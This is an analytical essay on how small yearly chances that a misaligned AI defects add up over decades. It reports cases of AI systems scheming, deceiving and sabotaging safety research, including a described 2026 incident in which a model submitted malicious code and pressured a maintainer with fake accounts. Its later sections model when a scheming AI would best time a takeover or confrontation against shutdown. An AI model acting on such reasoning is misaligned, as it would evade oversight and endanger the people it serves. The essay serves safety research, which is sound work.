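# Cumulative risk from an AI's latent disposition to defect

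## The argument that small yearly chances of defection add up

An AI system is misaligned when its aims differ from those of the people it works for. If such a system depends on people for hardware, electricity and permission to run, and expects to lose any open conflict with them, it may serve its own aims best by doing good work and waiting. Unlike an aligned system, it has a latent disposition to defect, which is a lasting willingness to act against those people if certain circumstances arise, on a scale that could cause a catastrophe. The disposition may never show in behaviour, just as a bank clerk who would empty the vault if the cameras failed will have the same record as an honest colleague if they never fail.

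The argument holds that an AI with a latent disposition to defect has some small chance each year of meeting an occasion to act on it, and that over decades these small chances add up to a large one. This is the usual reply to the view that such a disposition hardly matters if the occasion never arrives, since an AI that waits forever does no damage. The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with events that happen once, such as deaths and breakdowns. Nobody has measured a yearly rate of catastrophic defection for any AI system, so the rates in the worked examples below are illustrative.

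### The AI that waits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard name, the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he tells a story in which automated cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and the public concludes that smarter machines are safer. A research group then tests a promising general AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and finds that its behaviour also improves as it gets smarter. The researchers let it out, and disaster follows. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, but strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough. Its earlier good behaviour was real but depended on its weakness, which more intelligence eventually removes.

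The Alignment Forum entry *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why a weak misaligned AI would cooperate. Below some level of capability, the AI gains more from trade and coordination than it could take by force, and its operators can still shut it down or change its goals, so it has an incentive to look friendly. Above that level, neither reason applies.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, and two of his variants bear on how risk builds up over time. In one, the AI does not care whether it survives. It expects that if its programmers terminate it, they will build a successor with similar goals, and it might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers trust the next system more. Switching off the model would then not end the disposition. In the other, the AI has no plan at the start to betray anyone. Its final goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it pursues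 this by giving helpful answers and earning money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. This new idea could trigger the betrayal without anyone outside the system changing anything, and it is hard to say in which year it would come.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines the closely related case of a "schemer", a model that performs well in training to gain power later for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith's personal estimate is that if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is aware of its own situation and somewhat better than human level, the chance of getting a schemer is about 25%. This estimate does not cover how often a schemer would act on its disposition.

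Bostrom's AI strikes when it is strong enough, but Bostrom does not say how long that would take. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects to the habit of imagining takeovers as sudden. He argues that an advanced AI might be functionally immortal and that decades might mean little to it. It could spend them gathering resources and trust while people came to rely on it for energy grids, finance, healthcare, supply chains and eventually government decisions. In his view, resistance would be negligible by the time it moved openly.

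In Yampolskiy's account, people's position worsens with each year that passes without defection, so the danger grows as the AI waits. The compounding argument applies even if the AI's position never improves, as long as something could still trigger it to defect.

### The case for treating endless waiting as safety

The opposing claim is based on the idea that harm comes from acts, not from unexercised dispositions. Suppose a misaligned AI would defect only if it saw a good chance of success, and it never sees one. It writes the same code, gives the same answers and submits to the same shutdowns as an aligned AI would. The difference in motive leaves nobody worse off, so it seems odd to call one system dangerous and the other safe.

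Joe Carlsmith makes a related but more careful claim in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, part of a series of essays on alignment. He argues that an AI's motives need only together produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and need not be right in every conceivable situation. A dangerous input is one that gives the AI an option for "rogue behaviour", his term for unauthorised power-seeking, which covers smaller offences as well as catastrophic ones. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for real use even if somebody could construct a picture that fools it.

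People hold one another to much the same standard. In an earlier essay of the series, Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, how likely she thinks she is to get away with it, and how much she fears being caught. Most employers never learn what their staff would do if theft were easy and certain to succeed. They secure the payment system and hire people with ordinary scruples, and this works well enough. Nobody requires a colleague to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone would be.

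Carlsmith looks for safety partly in motives that reject rogue options even when those options are open. A purely patient AI lacks such motives, and he does not claim that patience is as good as alignment. He considers it extremely dangerous to count on smarter-than-human AIs turning down power if their drives are alien. His standard also covers everything the AI meets for as long as it runs. An AI doing varied work for fifty years meets far more than one doing narrow work for a week, and a single bad case may be enough for it to fail the standard.

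The opposing claim is therefore correct that an AI with this disposition behaves the same as one without it if the right moment to defect never comes. The dispute is about how likely it is that no such moment comes in a given period.

### From a yearly rate to a chance over decades

If an AI that has not yet defected has a 1% chance of defecting each year, the probability that it gets through the first year without defecting is 0.99. For two years the probability is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, and for n years it is 0.99 to the power n. Over fifty years that comes to 0.605, so the chance of at least one defection is 39.5%.

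Adding up fifty yearly chances of 1% would give 50%. This overstates the chance that the AI ever defects, because the sum includes the full 1% for the fortieth year even in cases where the AI already defected in the third.

A year is an arbitrary unit, and the risk may change from month to month, so a more general formula is useful. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the AI defects now, given that it has not yet defected. The survival probability, S, is the chance that it has not defected by a certain date. The period up to that date can be divided into many short steps of length Δt. The AI gets through each step without defecting with probability 1 − hΔt, where h is the hazard rate at that step, and S is the product of these probabilities.

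Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a small number x, ln(1 − x) is very nearly −x (for x = 0.01 it is −0.01005), so

ln S ≈ −(h₁Δt + h₂Δt + h₃Δt + …)

and the approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink. The sum in the brackets is the cumulative hazard, H. It follows that

S = e^(−H), and the chance of at least one defection is 1 − e^(−H).

If the rate is constant, H is the rate multiplied by the time. If the rate varies, H is the sum of the amounts for each period. For example, ten years at 0.5% a year followed by ten at 0.1% give H = 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, and the chance of defection is 5.8%. H is not a probability and can be larger than 1. Two hundred years at 1% a year give H = 2, which means a chance of about 86%.

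The constant-rate case is the simplest model in survival analysis. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies it to AI agents' failures on research-engineering tasks, with time measured in minutes of human working time. The paper's data do not concern defection, but its definitions still apply. Under a constant hazard rate, the chance of survival declines exponentially and falls to one half after a fixed time, the half-life, which equals 0.693 divided by the rate. The process is also memoryless, so an AI that has behaved well for forty years would be exactly as likely to defect in the next year as it was in its first. This is a strong assumption about the AI and its surroundings, which the formula does not justify.

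The table applies the formula to two illustrative rates.

| Illustrative constant rate | Chance within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 693 years |
| 1% a year | 9.5% | 39.3% | 63.2% | 69 years |

The figure of 9.5% appears twice because a century at 0.1% a year and a decade at 1% a year have the same cumulative hazard, H = 0.1. While H is small, the probability of defection is almost equal to H, so doubling the time roughly doubles the risk. As H grows, the probability rises more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%.

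Both rows assume that the disposition is present. Giving it a 25% probability, Carlsmith's figure for schemers, used here only as an example, would cut the 63.2% to about 16%. The choice of row matters more than this adjustment. An AI with the disposition would probably defect within a century at one rate but not at the other, and no observation yet shows which rate, if either, is close to correct.

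### The argument, premise by premise

With the arithmetic in place, the compounding argument runs as follows.

1. The latent disposition to defect persists.
2. In each year that it persists, there is some chance that a trigger occurs, meaning any event that turns the disposition into action.
3. Those yearly chances do not shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.
4. The years are independent enough for the chances to compound.
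5. So, given enough time, defection becomes almost certain.

The conclusion follows. If the yearly chances add up without limit, H grows without limit, e^(−H) shrinks towards zero and the chance of defection approaches 1. Premise 4 is included because people tend to estimate each year's chance as though looking at that year alone. A true hazard rate is already conditional on there having been no defection in earlier years, so if premise 3 could be stated in terms of true hazard rates, premise 4 would be unnecessary.

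Premise 1 is false if developers retire the model or train the disposition out before a trigger arrives, and no successor inherits it. The disposition might also wear away without anyone intending it. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* describes the worry that constant pressure during training could gradually make an aligned system misaligned, but notes that this reasoning is suspiciously general because it applies equally well to a covertly misaligned system. Covert misalignment may therefore be no more stable than alignment. On the other hand, the disposition could outlast the model, as with Bostrom's AI that is content to be terminated because it expects the next model to share its goals.

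Premise 2 is false if there are long stretches when nothing could happen that would make defection look better to the AI than carrying on with its work. Yampolskiy thinks there is no hope of this with a superintelligence. In an interview on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), he compares the search for a controllable one to the search for perpetual motion. He says people would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, no matter what new data it encounters or how much it improves itself, and even if malevolent people gain access to it or somebody hacks it. This is a useful list of possible triggers, but as an argument it shows at most that the yearly chance of defection is above zero, which is all that premise 2 requires.

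Yampolskiy (2019) holds that every security system eventually fails, and that a single failure of a superintelligent system, unlike an ordinary breach, may leave no chance of recovery. The argument therefore concerns the chance of *at least one* defection rather than how well the system behaves on average.

Premise 3 is false if the yearly chance of defection falls so quickly that its sum over all future years is finite. The cumulative chance then levels off below certainty. Yampolskiy does not address this possibility when he tells Hagens that, without control, it is "a question of time" before a superintelligence does something to humanity. His well-known figure of 99% for human extinction does not settle the matter either, because no one could derive a yearly chance of defection from it. When asked about the number, he said that it expresses his belief that controlled superintelligence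 is impossible, and that the individual nines do not correspond to any property of a model.

Premise 4 is false if the same lasting fact determines whether the AI defects in every year. For example, the AI's only workable plan might depend on a flaw in its security. The AI would use such a flaw early, so each year without defection is some evidence that the flaw does not exist, in which case fifty years are hardly riskier than one.

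Even if all four premises are granted, "given enough time" may mean a very long time. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of defection reaches 99% after about 460 years. At 0.1% a year this takes about 4,600 years, and at 0.001% about 460,000. At that lowest rate, the chance of defection over the next fifty years is 0.05%. Practical equivalence is the claim that, over some stated period, a patient misaligned AI does no more expected harm than an aligned one. If the rate is low enough and the period short enough, this could be nearly true of an AI that would almost certainly defect eventually.

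## How a conditional disposition becomes a yearly rate

Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property concerning what a thing would do under certain conditions. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* points out that a vase is fragile even when nobody is near enough to hit it, or when it sits in bubble wrap.

A vase's chance of breaking this year depends on both how fragile it is and where it is kept. Two identical vases are equally fragile, but one on a nursery shelf is more likely to break than one in a locked cupboard. Similarly, two copies of an AI model have the same dispositions, but a copy that summarises documents offline will have fewer chances to defect than one that runs a data centre.

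The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes an account by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that comes close to turning dispositions into probabilities. On this account, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which it is struck. But there are infinitely many possible cases and no obvious way to weight them. A yearly rate requires weighting each case by how often it actually occurs.

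### Occasions and the threshold

Suppose an AI has opportunities to defect at an average rate of ν (nu) per year. Each time, it forms an estimate, q, of the chance that an attempt would succeed, and it acts only if q exceeds its action threshold, θ (theta). For now θ is fixed, although the threshold an AI would choose depends on what it gains by waiting.

In a short time Δt, an occasion arrives with probability νΔt. The probability that it looks good enough is P(q > θ), the share of occasions on which the estimate exceeds the threshold. Multiplying the two gives the chance of defection in that time, and dividing by Δt gives the hazard rate:

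h = ν × P(q > θ)

The yearly rate is the same however finely one counts occasions. Counting every login, rather than only security lapses, makes ν larger and the share above the threshold smaller, but their product does not change.

Economists use the same formula for unemployment. In *Reservation Wages and the Duration of Unemployment* (1999), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, the rate of leaving unemployment equals the rate at which job offers arrive multiplied by the chance that an offer's wage is above the lowest the person would accept. Engineers have a similar model for materials under stress. *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold* (2010) describes "extreme shock" models, in which shocks of random size arrive at random times and the system fails at the first one above a threshold.

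Suppose, for illustration, that an AI meets 20 occasions a year and that 1 in 10,000 of them exceeds the threshold. The hazard rate is 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year. Over fifty years the AI meets about a thousand occasions, and the chance that it acts on at least one of them is 9.5%.

To work out what happens if the threshold or the occasions change, one has to assume something about how the estimates vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, ln(q/(1 − q)), which has no upper or lower limit. A threshold that 1 in 10,000 occasions exceeds is then 3.72 standard deviations above the average occasion. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread.)

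| Illustrative case | Occasions a year | Share above threshold | Hazard rate per year | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Twice as many occasions | 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 18% |
| Threshold one standard deviation higher | 20 | about 1 in 850,000 | 0.0024% | 0.12% |
| Average occasion one standard deviation better | 20 | about 1 in 300 | 6.5% | 96% |

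Doubling the number of occasions doubles the yearly rate, but making the average occasion one standard deviation more favorable to defection multiplies it by more than thirty. Under these assumptions, giving an AI somewhat wider permissions could add more risk than giving it twice as much work.

The size of these effects depends on assuming a bell curve. The Reserve Bank paper instead assumes that wage offers follow a Pareto distribution, in which very high values are much more common. If the odds of successful defection followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, an AI that doubled the odds it required would only halve its rate of defection. Nobody knows which distribution better fits the odds a real AI would face, so nobody can say how much safety a higher threshold would add.

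The rate is constant only if ν, θ and the spread of estimates all stay the same. Some shock models drop this assumption. In Gut and Hüsler's model, which the 2010 paper describes, a large but nonfatal shock lowers the threshold for the next one. An AI's threshold might also rise or fall after a near miss.

### What can trigger defection

The formula describes an AI that weighs its chances and defects when they look good. The trigger may be a real opportunity, in which an attempt would probably succeed. For example, the monitoring software might fail on a day when the AI has administrator access to the company's servers.

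The AI may also defect because it wrongly believes it has such an opportunity, since q is only its estimate. False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems are a well-studied parallel. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the risk that the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to one. Between 1977 and 1983, American systems produced between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year, and either none or two more serious ones. In the model, a serious alarm leads to war only if officers treat it as a likely attack and leaders then decide to launch. The rate of war from these alarms is therefore their rate multiplied by the probabilities of those two steps, just as the formula above multiplies the rate of occasions by the chance that one exceeds the threshold.

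Errors of judgement can raise the rate considerably. Suppose that in the worked example the true chances of success follow the bell curve, and the AI's estimates have a random error with half that spread. The share of occasions on which the AI's estimate exceeds the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 4.4 in 10,000. At least three quarters of the resulting defections would be mistakes, made when the true chance of success was below the threshold. An AI that knew how unreliable its estimates were could correct for this by trusting its most optimistic ones less. A mistaken attempt is also more likely to fail, although a failed attempt could still do great damage.

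In a recent incident on a much smaller scale, a model acted after reasoning mistakenly about its situation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This was not defection in the sense used here, since the model was working on a task its testers had set. It is also unclear how much the mistaken belief mattered, because the model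 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

The machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger describes two other kinds of trigger in *AI might surprise itself by going rogue*, a post from June 2026. One is longer reflection, which may change what an AI thinks its values require. Krueger compares this to a person too busy with work and family to ask whether they are living the life they want. After a few weeks alone, they decide that they are not, quit their job and get a divorce. An AI that thought for long enough might conclude that obeying people was not the best way to realise its values. Developers would find this hard to test for, because AIs are likely to think for longer in real use than in tests.

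The other trigger is a wholly new experience. Krueger's example is the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*, who becomes a drug kingpin. He has not decided to become one when he first helps to cook methamphetamine, and at first he keeps surprising himself with how far he will go. An AI might similarly have a potential to seize power that it does not know about and that only the right situation would reveal. Krueger is mainly concerned with cases in which many copies defect at once, but either trigger could also affect a single copy.

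Krueger's argument rests on comparisons with people, one of them fictional, rather than experiments. A midlife crisis shows that reflection can overturn settled habits, but few people who go through one become dangerous. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how often an AI that had second thoughts would defect rather than complain or refuse to work.

One might also object that such an AI has no disposition to defect until reflection gives it one. The encyclopedia discusses a similar puzzle about a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Strictly speaking, the dead wire is not disposed to conduct electricity, but anyone who touches it will still get a shock. Similarly, a hazard rate measures how often defection occurs, so it includes defections that follow reflection whether or not the AI was already disposed to defect.

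The last kind of trigger is chance variation in output. A language model picks each word or part of a word at random, weighted by probability, so it can act differently in the same situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. The runs may have differed partly by chance and partly because they reached different situations, and the count alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

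A model is unlikely to complete a catastrophic plan with thousands of steps by chance if every step needs an improbable draw. The risk is greater if one improbable sentence early on is enough, because the model then continues from what it has already written. Some sampling settings exclude the least likely words, which rules out any action that would have to begin with one of them.

If several kinds of trigger operate independently, their rates add up. For example, if real opportunities contributed 0.05% a year, mistaken beliefs 0.15% and the other three kinds 0.1% between them, the total would be 0.3% a year. These figures are also illustrative.

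### Patience requires self-knowledge

A deliberate schemer knows that it wants to defect, so it can turn down mediocre opportunities and wait for a better one. If it becomes more cautious, it can raise θ until almost no opportunity qualifies. The claim that a patient AI is as good as an aligned one depends on this ability.

An AI that would be surprised by its own defection has no plan to defect that it could postpone. Its yearly rate of defection depends on how often its work leads it into long reflection or unfamiliar situations, and it has no reason to avoid either. Patience can remove the risk from real opportunities and reduce the risk from mistaken beliefs, but it does not reduce the risk from reflection, new experience or chance, even in an AI whose threshold for defecting is so high that no occasion ever exceeds it.

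Reflection can also lead an AI to conclude that it should stop obeying people, but the AI may not act at once. It may instead become a schemer with its own threshold for acting, and the formula for occasions then applies to it.

Asking the AI about its intentions would not reliably expose the danger. A schemer would have reason to lie, and an AI that did not know what it would do could honestly give a reassuring answer. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5's statements about harming people were a poor guide to whether it attacked, and the researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Testing behaviour directly is also difficult. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* notes that alignment tests have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, whereas ordinary tests only establish what it can do. Testers can stage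 a security lapse, but the AI might defect only after an experience that nobody has thought of.

### When a disposition has no steady rate

Suppose an AI would defect only if it found a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 5. No such proof exists, so P(q > θ) is exactly zero and the AI will never defect. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan hold that dispositions with impossible triggers exist, and Vetter argues against them in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, but the rate is zero either way. If the AI would instead defect whenever it *believed* it had found a proof, the rate might not be zero, because a faulty proof would be enough.

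A possible trigger can also have a rate of zero if something keeps it from working. Philosophers call the packing around a glass a "mask" because the glass remains fragile but does not break when struck. Restrictions on what an AI can reach could have the same effect, but only while they stay in place and work. A disposition to defect does not by itself imply a positive rate of defection, so anyone who relies on the compounding argument has to show separately that triggers occur.

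A constant yearly rate misrepresents the risk from an AI that is certain to defect on a known date. Suppose the date is ten years after the AI goes into service. The chance that it has defected is zero until that day and 100% from then on. Someone who treated this as "one defection in ten years" and assumed a constant rate of 10% a year would calculate a 39% chance of defection within five years, when the true chance is zero, and a 63% chance within ten, when it is 100%. Retiring the AI in the ninth year would remove the danger completely.

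If the operators know only that the date lies somewhere in the next ten years, with each year equally likely, a hazard rate again becomes a useful description of what they know. They should assign a 10% probability to defection in the first year. If the AI has not defected by the start of the second year, the probability for that year is one in nine, and if it has not defected by the start of the final year, the probability is 100%.

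A trigger that requires several rare conditions at once usually has a low rate, but that rate is easy to underestimate. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, broke the path to a nuclear war over Cuba into steps. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started a crisis, or 6% a year. Only one of the three did, so the crisis rate is one third of 6%, or 2% a year. Hellman estimated a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of nuclear weapons, so the rate of nuclear use is 0.2% to 1% a year. These probabilities can be multiplied because each one assumes that the previous step has already happened.

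Multiplying the overall probabilities of several conditions can give a badly wrong answer when the conditions are not independent. Suppose an AI would defect only if three safeguards were down together, and each is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down one millionth of the time, and 20 randomly timed occasions a year give a rate of 0.002% a year. If a single kind of power failure disables all three for 0.1% of the time, the rate is at least 2% a year, a thousand times higher, even though each safeguard is still down only 1% of the time.

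In Barrett and colleagues' model of mistaken nuclear launch by the United States or Russia, a crisis makes several things worse at once. They assume that in calm periods leaders would consider launching only if both satellites and radar indicated an attack, but that in a crisis one of them may be enough. On the average of their assumptions, the two countries are in crisis only about 0.16% of the time. Yet when they assumed that a mistaken launch was impossible outside a crisis, their mean estimate fell only by half, from 2% to 1% a year. The lower estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.001% to 5% a year, but the calculation shows how a rate that is zero on almost every day can average 1% a year.

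## When a misaligned AI gains by waiting

In the formula for occasions, the action threshold θ was given. An AI that plans ahead would choose its threshold by comparing what it could gain by defecting now with what it would keep by waiting, including the chance to defect later on better terms. Whether and when it defects depends on how that comparison changes over time. This applies only to defection the AI chooses, since it cannot postpone a trigger it does not foresee.

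### Now or never

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that people may shut down. The AI receives a reward r in each time step in which it runs. It multiplies a reward one step away by a discount factor γ (gamma), which is below 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. A γ close to 1 means the AI is far-sighted. In each step, people shut the AI down permanently with probability p, after which it receives nothing. The AI can end this threat at any time by confronting them. Confrontation always succeeds but brings a one-time loss of C. Afterwards, the AI receives r in every step with no risk of shutdown.

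If the AI cooperates for ever, it is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t, so its expected rewards are worth

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it confronts people at once, it gives up the first step's reward, pays C and earns r from the next step onwards, which is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. Confrontation pays if this is the larger amount, or in other words if

C < r[γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))].

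For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the two terms in the square brackets are 99 and 50.25. The AI gains by confronting people if the confrontation itself takes away less than about 48.7r, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward.

In this model, an AI never gains by waiting to confront people. If confronting them now is worth V, waiting one step first is worth r + γ(1 − p)V, because the AI collects one more reward and then has V only if it is still running. This is less than V exactly when V exceeds the value of cooperating forever. An AI that would gain by confrontation therefore loses by delaying it. Nothing in the model changes with time, so an AI that would not gain today will face the same choice tomorrow and decide the same way. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or reduced what the AI must give up to achieve it.

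The assumption that confrontation always succeeds also leaves out what a patient AI would be waiting for, which is a better chance of success. Suppose confrontation succeeds with probability s, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. Confrontation is then worth sγr/(1 − γ) − C. If C is zero, the AI gains from confrontation only if s is greater than its action threshold, which is the value of cooperating divided by the value of certain success. The table gives this threshold for γ = 0.99 and four illustrative risks of shutdown.

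| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating for ever | Highest cost worth paying if success is certain | Lowest chance of success worth taking if the cost is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2r | 89.8r | 9% |
| 1% | 50.3r | 48.7r | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91.0r | 8.0r | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99.0r | none | none |

An AI that expects people to shut it down soon would attempt a takeover even at poor odds, while one that sees little risk of shutdown would wait until success was nearly certain. In the last row, the AI would not confront people even if it were certain to succeed and lost nothing but one step's reward, because the threat of shutdown is too small to justify that loss. This result is partly an artefact of the model, in which a successful takeover brings the AI only safety from shutdown. A real takeover might also bring it far more resources.

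Saklakov also considers a game in which people know the AI's incentives. They shut the AI down first if it would lose nothing by confronting them, so the two sides can coexist only if confrontation would leave the AI worse off. This result depends on people knowing the AI's incentives, which a schemer would hide.

Saklakov concludes from theorems about randomly chosen reward functions that almost any misaligned AI would try to escape the threat of shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such arguments need much stronger assumptions about an AI's goals. Staying in operation may help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so what the AI does depends on how much weight it gives each goal. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. In Saklakov's terms, an AI with such goals faces a higher C, and it might never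 find confrontation worthwhile even though it is misaligned.

### When the odds improve with time

Suppose that an attempt made after t years succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−gt). The chance starts at zero and approaches certainty, and g determines how quickly. Suppose also that developers replace the AI, or retrain it so that its aims are gone, at a constant removal rate δ (delta). The AI is still there after t years with probability e^(−δt), so the probability that it waits t years and then succeeds is

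W(t) = e^(−δt)(1 − e^(−gt)).

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. W is greatest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

g e^(−gt) = δ(1 − e^(−gt)).

The left side is the rate at which the odds are still improving, and the right side is the rate at which the AI loses its existing odds through removal. Solving for t gives the best moment to act:

t* = (1/g) ln(1 + g/δ).

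The chance of success at that moment is g/(g + δ). The table uses a g of 0.1 a year and is only an illustration, because nobody has measured g or δ for a misaligned AI.

| Removal rate δ per year | Average time before removal | Best moment to act | Chance of success then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 4 years | 33% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 11 years | 67% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 24 years | 91% |
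| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 46 years | 99% |

An AI that expected to last about five years would act after four, although it would probably fail. The decades of patience that Yampolskiy imagines would make sense here only for an AI that expected to stay in service for decades. Discounting the future has the same effect as the risk of removal. An AI with a removal rate of 1% a year should act after 24 years, but if it also discounts the future by 4% a year, it should act after 11.

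As δ approaches zero, t* grows without limit. An AI that faced no removal and did not discount the future could always improve its odds slightly by waiting another year, so it might wait for ever and gain nothing. It would do better to act once its odds reached 99% or so. In any case, the removal rate would be exactly zero only if developers never replaced or retrained the model.

An AI might also wait forever because its chance of success never becomes good enough, but only if it has something to lose by trying. If the chance levelled off at 5% rather than 100%, W would be one twentieth as large at every date but would peak on the same date, so an AI with nothing to lose would still try.

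A misaligned AI gains by waiting only if it has something to lose, which cooperation can provide. Let c be the value of lasting cooperation as a fraction of the value of a successful takeover, after allowing for the risk that the AI is removed. If the chance of success never rises above c, the AI does best never to attempt a takeover. If the chance eventually approaches certainty, cooperation only delays the attempt and adds (1/g) ln(1/(1 − c)) to the best waiting time. With g = 0.1, cooperation worth half as much as a takeover adds about 7 years, and cooperation worth 90% as much adds about 23.

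The calculation also assumes the AI's position improves. If people's defences improved faster than the AI's abilities, its chance of success would fall, and it would again have to choose between defecting now and never defecting.

### What an AI stands to lose while it waits

Removal covers more than switching a model off. If further training replaced an AI's goal with another that was equally meaningless to people, developers would see no difference, but by the AI's own standards the change would be as bad as deletion. Developers might also correct its goals deliberately, or abandon the model because a better one had appeared or the company's leadership had changed. An AI that foresaw this might act early, despite poor odds of success. The first takeover attempt could then come from a weaker system than people expect, which would give them a better chance of defeating it.

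Carlsmith notes that scheming usually works only if the AI's goals survive until there is an adequate opportunity to escape. Surviving one training run is not enough, because the opportunity may come only to a later model. Some AIs would have less reason to wait because they would be content with less, such as a brief period of activity on an internet that people still control.

It is unclear how quickly training would change a hidden goal. If a model already performs well in order to protect its goal, training does not specifically push that goal to change or to stay the same, so it might drift as a side effect. The model might accept a small drift if waiting gives it better odds of defecting successfully.

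Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future should expect more capable successors to make them obsolete. Such an AI could still get part of what it wants if a successor took over and served its goals. The successor might happen to share those goals, but two misaligned AIs could easily want different things. The successor might reward the earlier AI for helping, but the two cannot agree terms in advance. The earlier AI might try to shape its successor's aims during training, but it would have to do so secretly, and its own developers had failed to give it the aims they intended even though they could work openly.

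Redwood Research illustrates the problem with a fictional model in March 2028 that never attempts a takeover. It finds security flaws in its data centre, but none is likely enough to lead to success to be worth the risk of getting caught. It also sabotages AI safety research whenever it sees a subtle way to. That December, the company releases a more capable misaligned model, and this eventually leads to a takeover. The first model waits for as long as it exists, but people still end up worse off than they would have with an aligned one.

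An AI with poor odds and a short expected life also has reason to bargain. It could trade with people, press for legal rights, or argue openly for its values in writings that might outlast it. Redwood Research suggests paying such AIs, through a foundation that represents their interests, to reveal their misalignment and stop sabotaging safety work.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes several obstacles to bargaining. Either side may doubt that the other will keep its promises, and a company may lack the authority to promise an AI a share of future resources. If AI progress is fast, a deal could also be useful for only a very short time. Earlier, the company might get everything it wanted from the AI through ordinary security measures, and later the AI might be too powerful to accept anything the company could offer. Bargaining is a real alternative to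 an early attempt, but people would have to prepare for it in advance.

Early systems may also be less rational than the calculation assumes. Some might try to break out when they have no hope of succeeding, and others might wait long past the best time to act. An AI with a realistic chance of taking over the world would need sound judgement about most things, but training might never have taught it to reason well about what will happen to its own goals.

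### When cooperation is the better gamble

Carlsmith gives a fuller account of when it is rational for an AI to seek power. The AI must be able to make plans, and those plans must determine what it does. It must also consider going rogue, and care about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain and use power. If an AI cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes, stolen computing power may arrive too late to help.

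Whether such an AI then acts depends on the same factors as the employee's choice about stealing the $10 million. Besides the chance of success, q, Carlsmith names ambition (A, the value of the power gained), inhibition (I, the objection to the methods), failure aversion (F, how bad failure would be) and satisfaction (B, the value of the best alternative). He does not put these into a formula, but if all four are on one scale, an attempt is worthwhile when

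q(A − I) − (1 − q)F > B.

Solving for q gives the action threshold:

θ = (B + F)/(A − I + F).

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and F is 10. With no inhibition, the AI acts if its chance of success is above 27%. An inhibition of 50 raises that threshold to 50%. At 80 or more, no chance of success is high enough, so the AI never acts however long it runs, and its safety does not depend on its odds staying poor.

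Carlsmith points out that classic arguments about AI takeover tend to assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure and can look for a route that avoids whatever it objects to, so even a slight preference for taking over is enough to make it try. Weaker AIs have more to weigh, so people can influence their choice both by making takeover less likely to succeed and by making the alternative more attractive.

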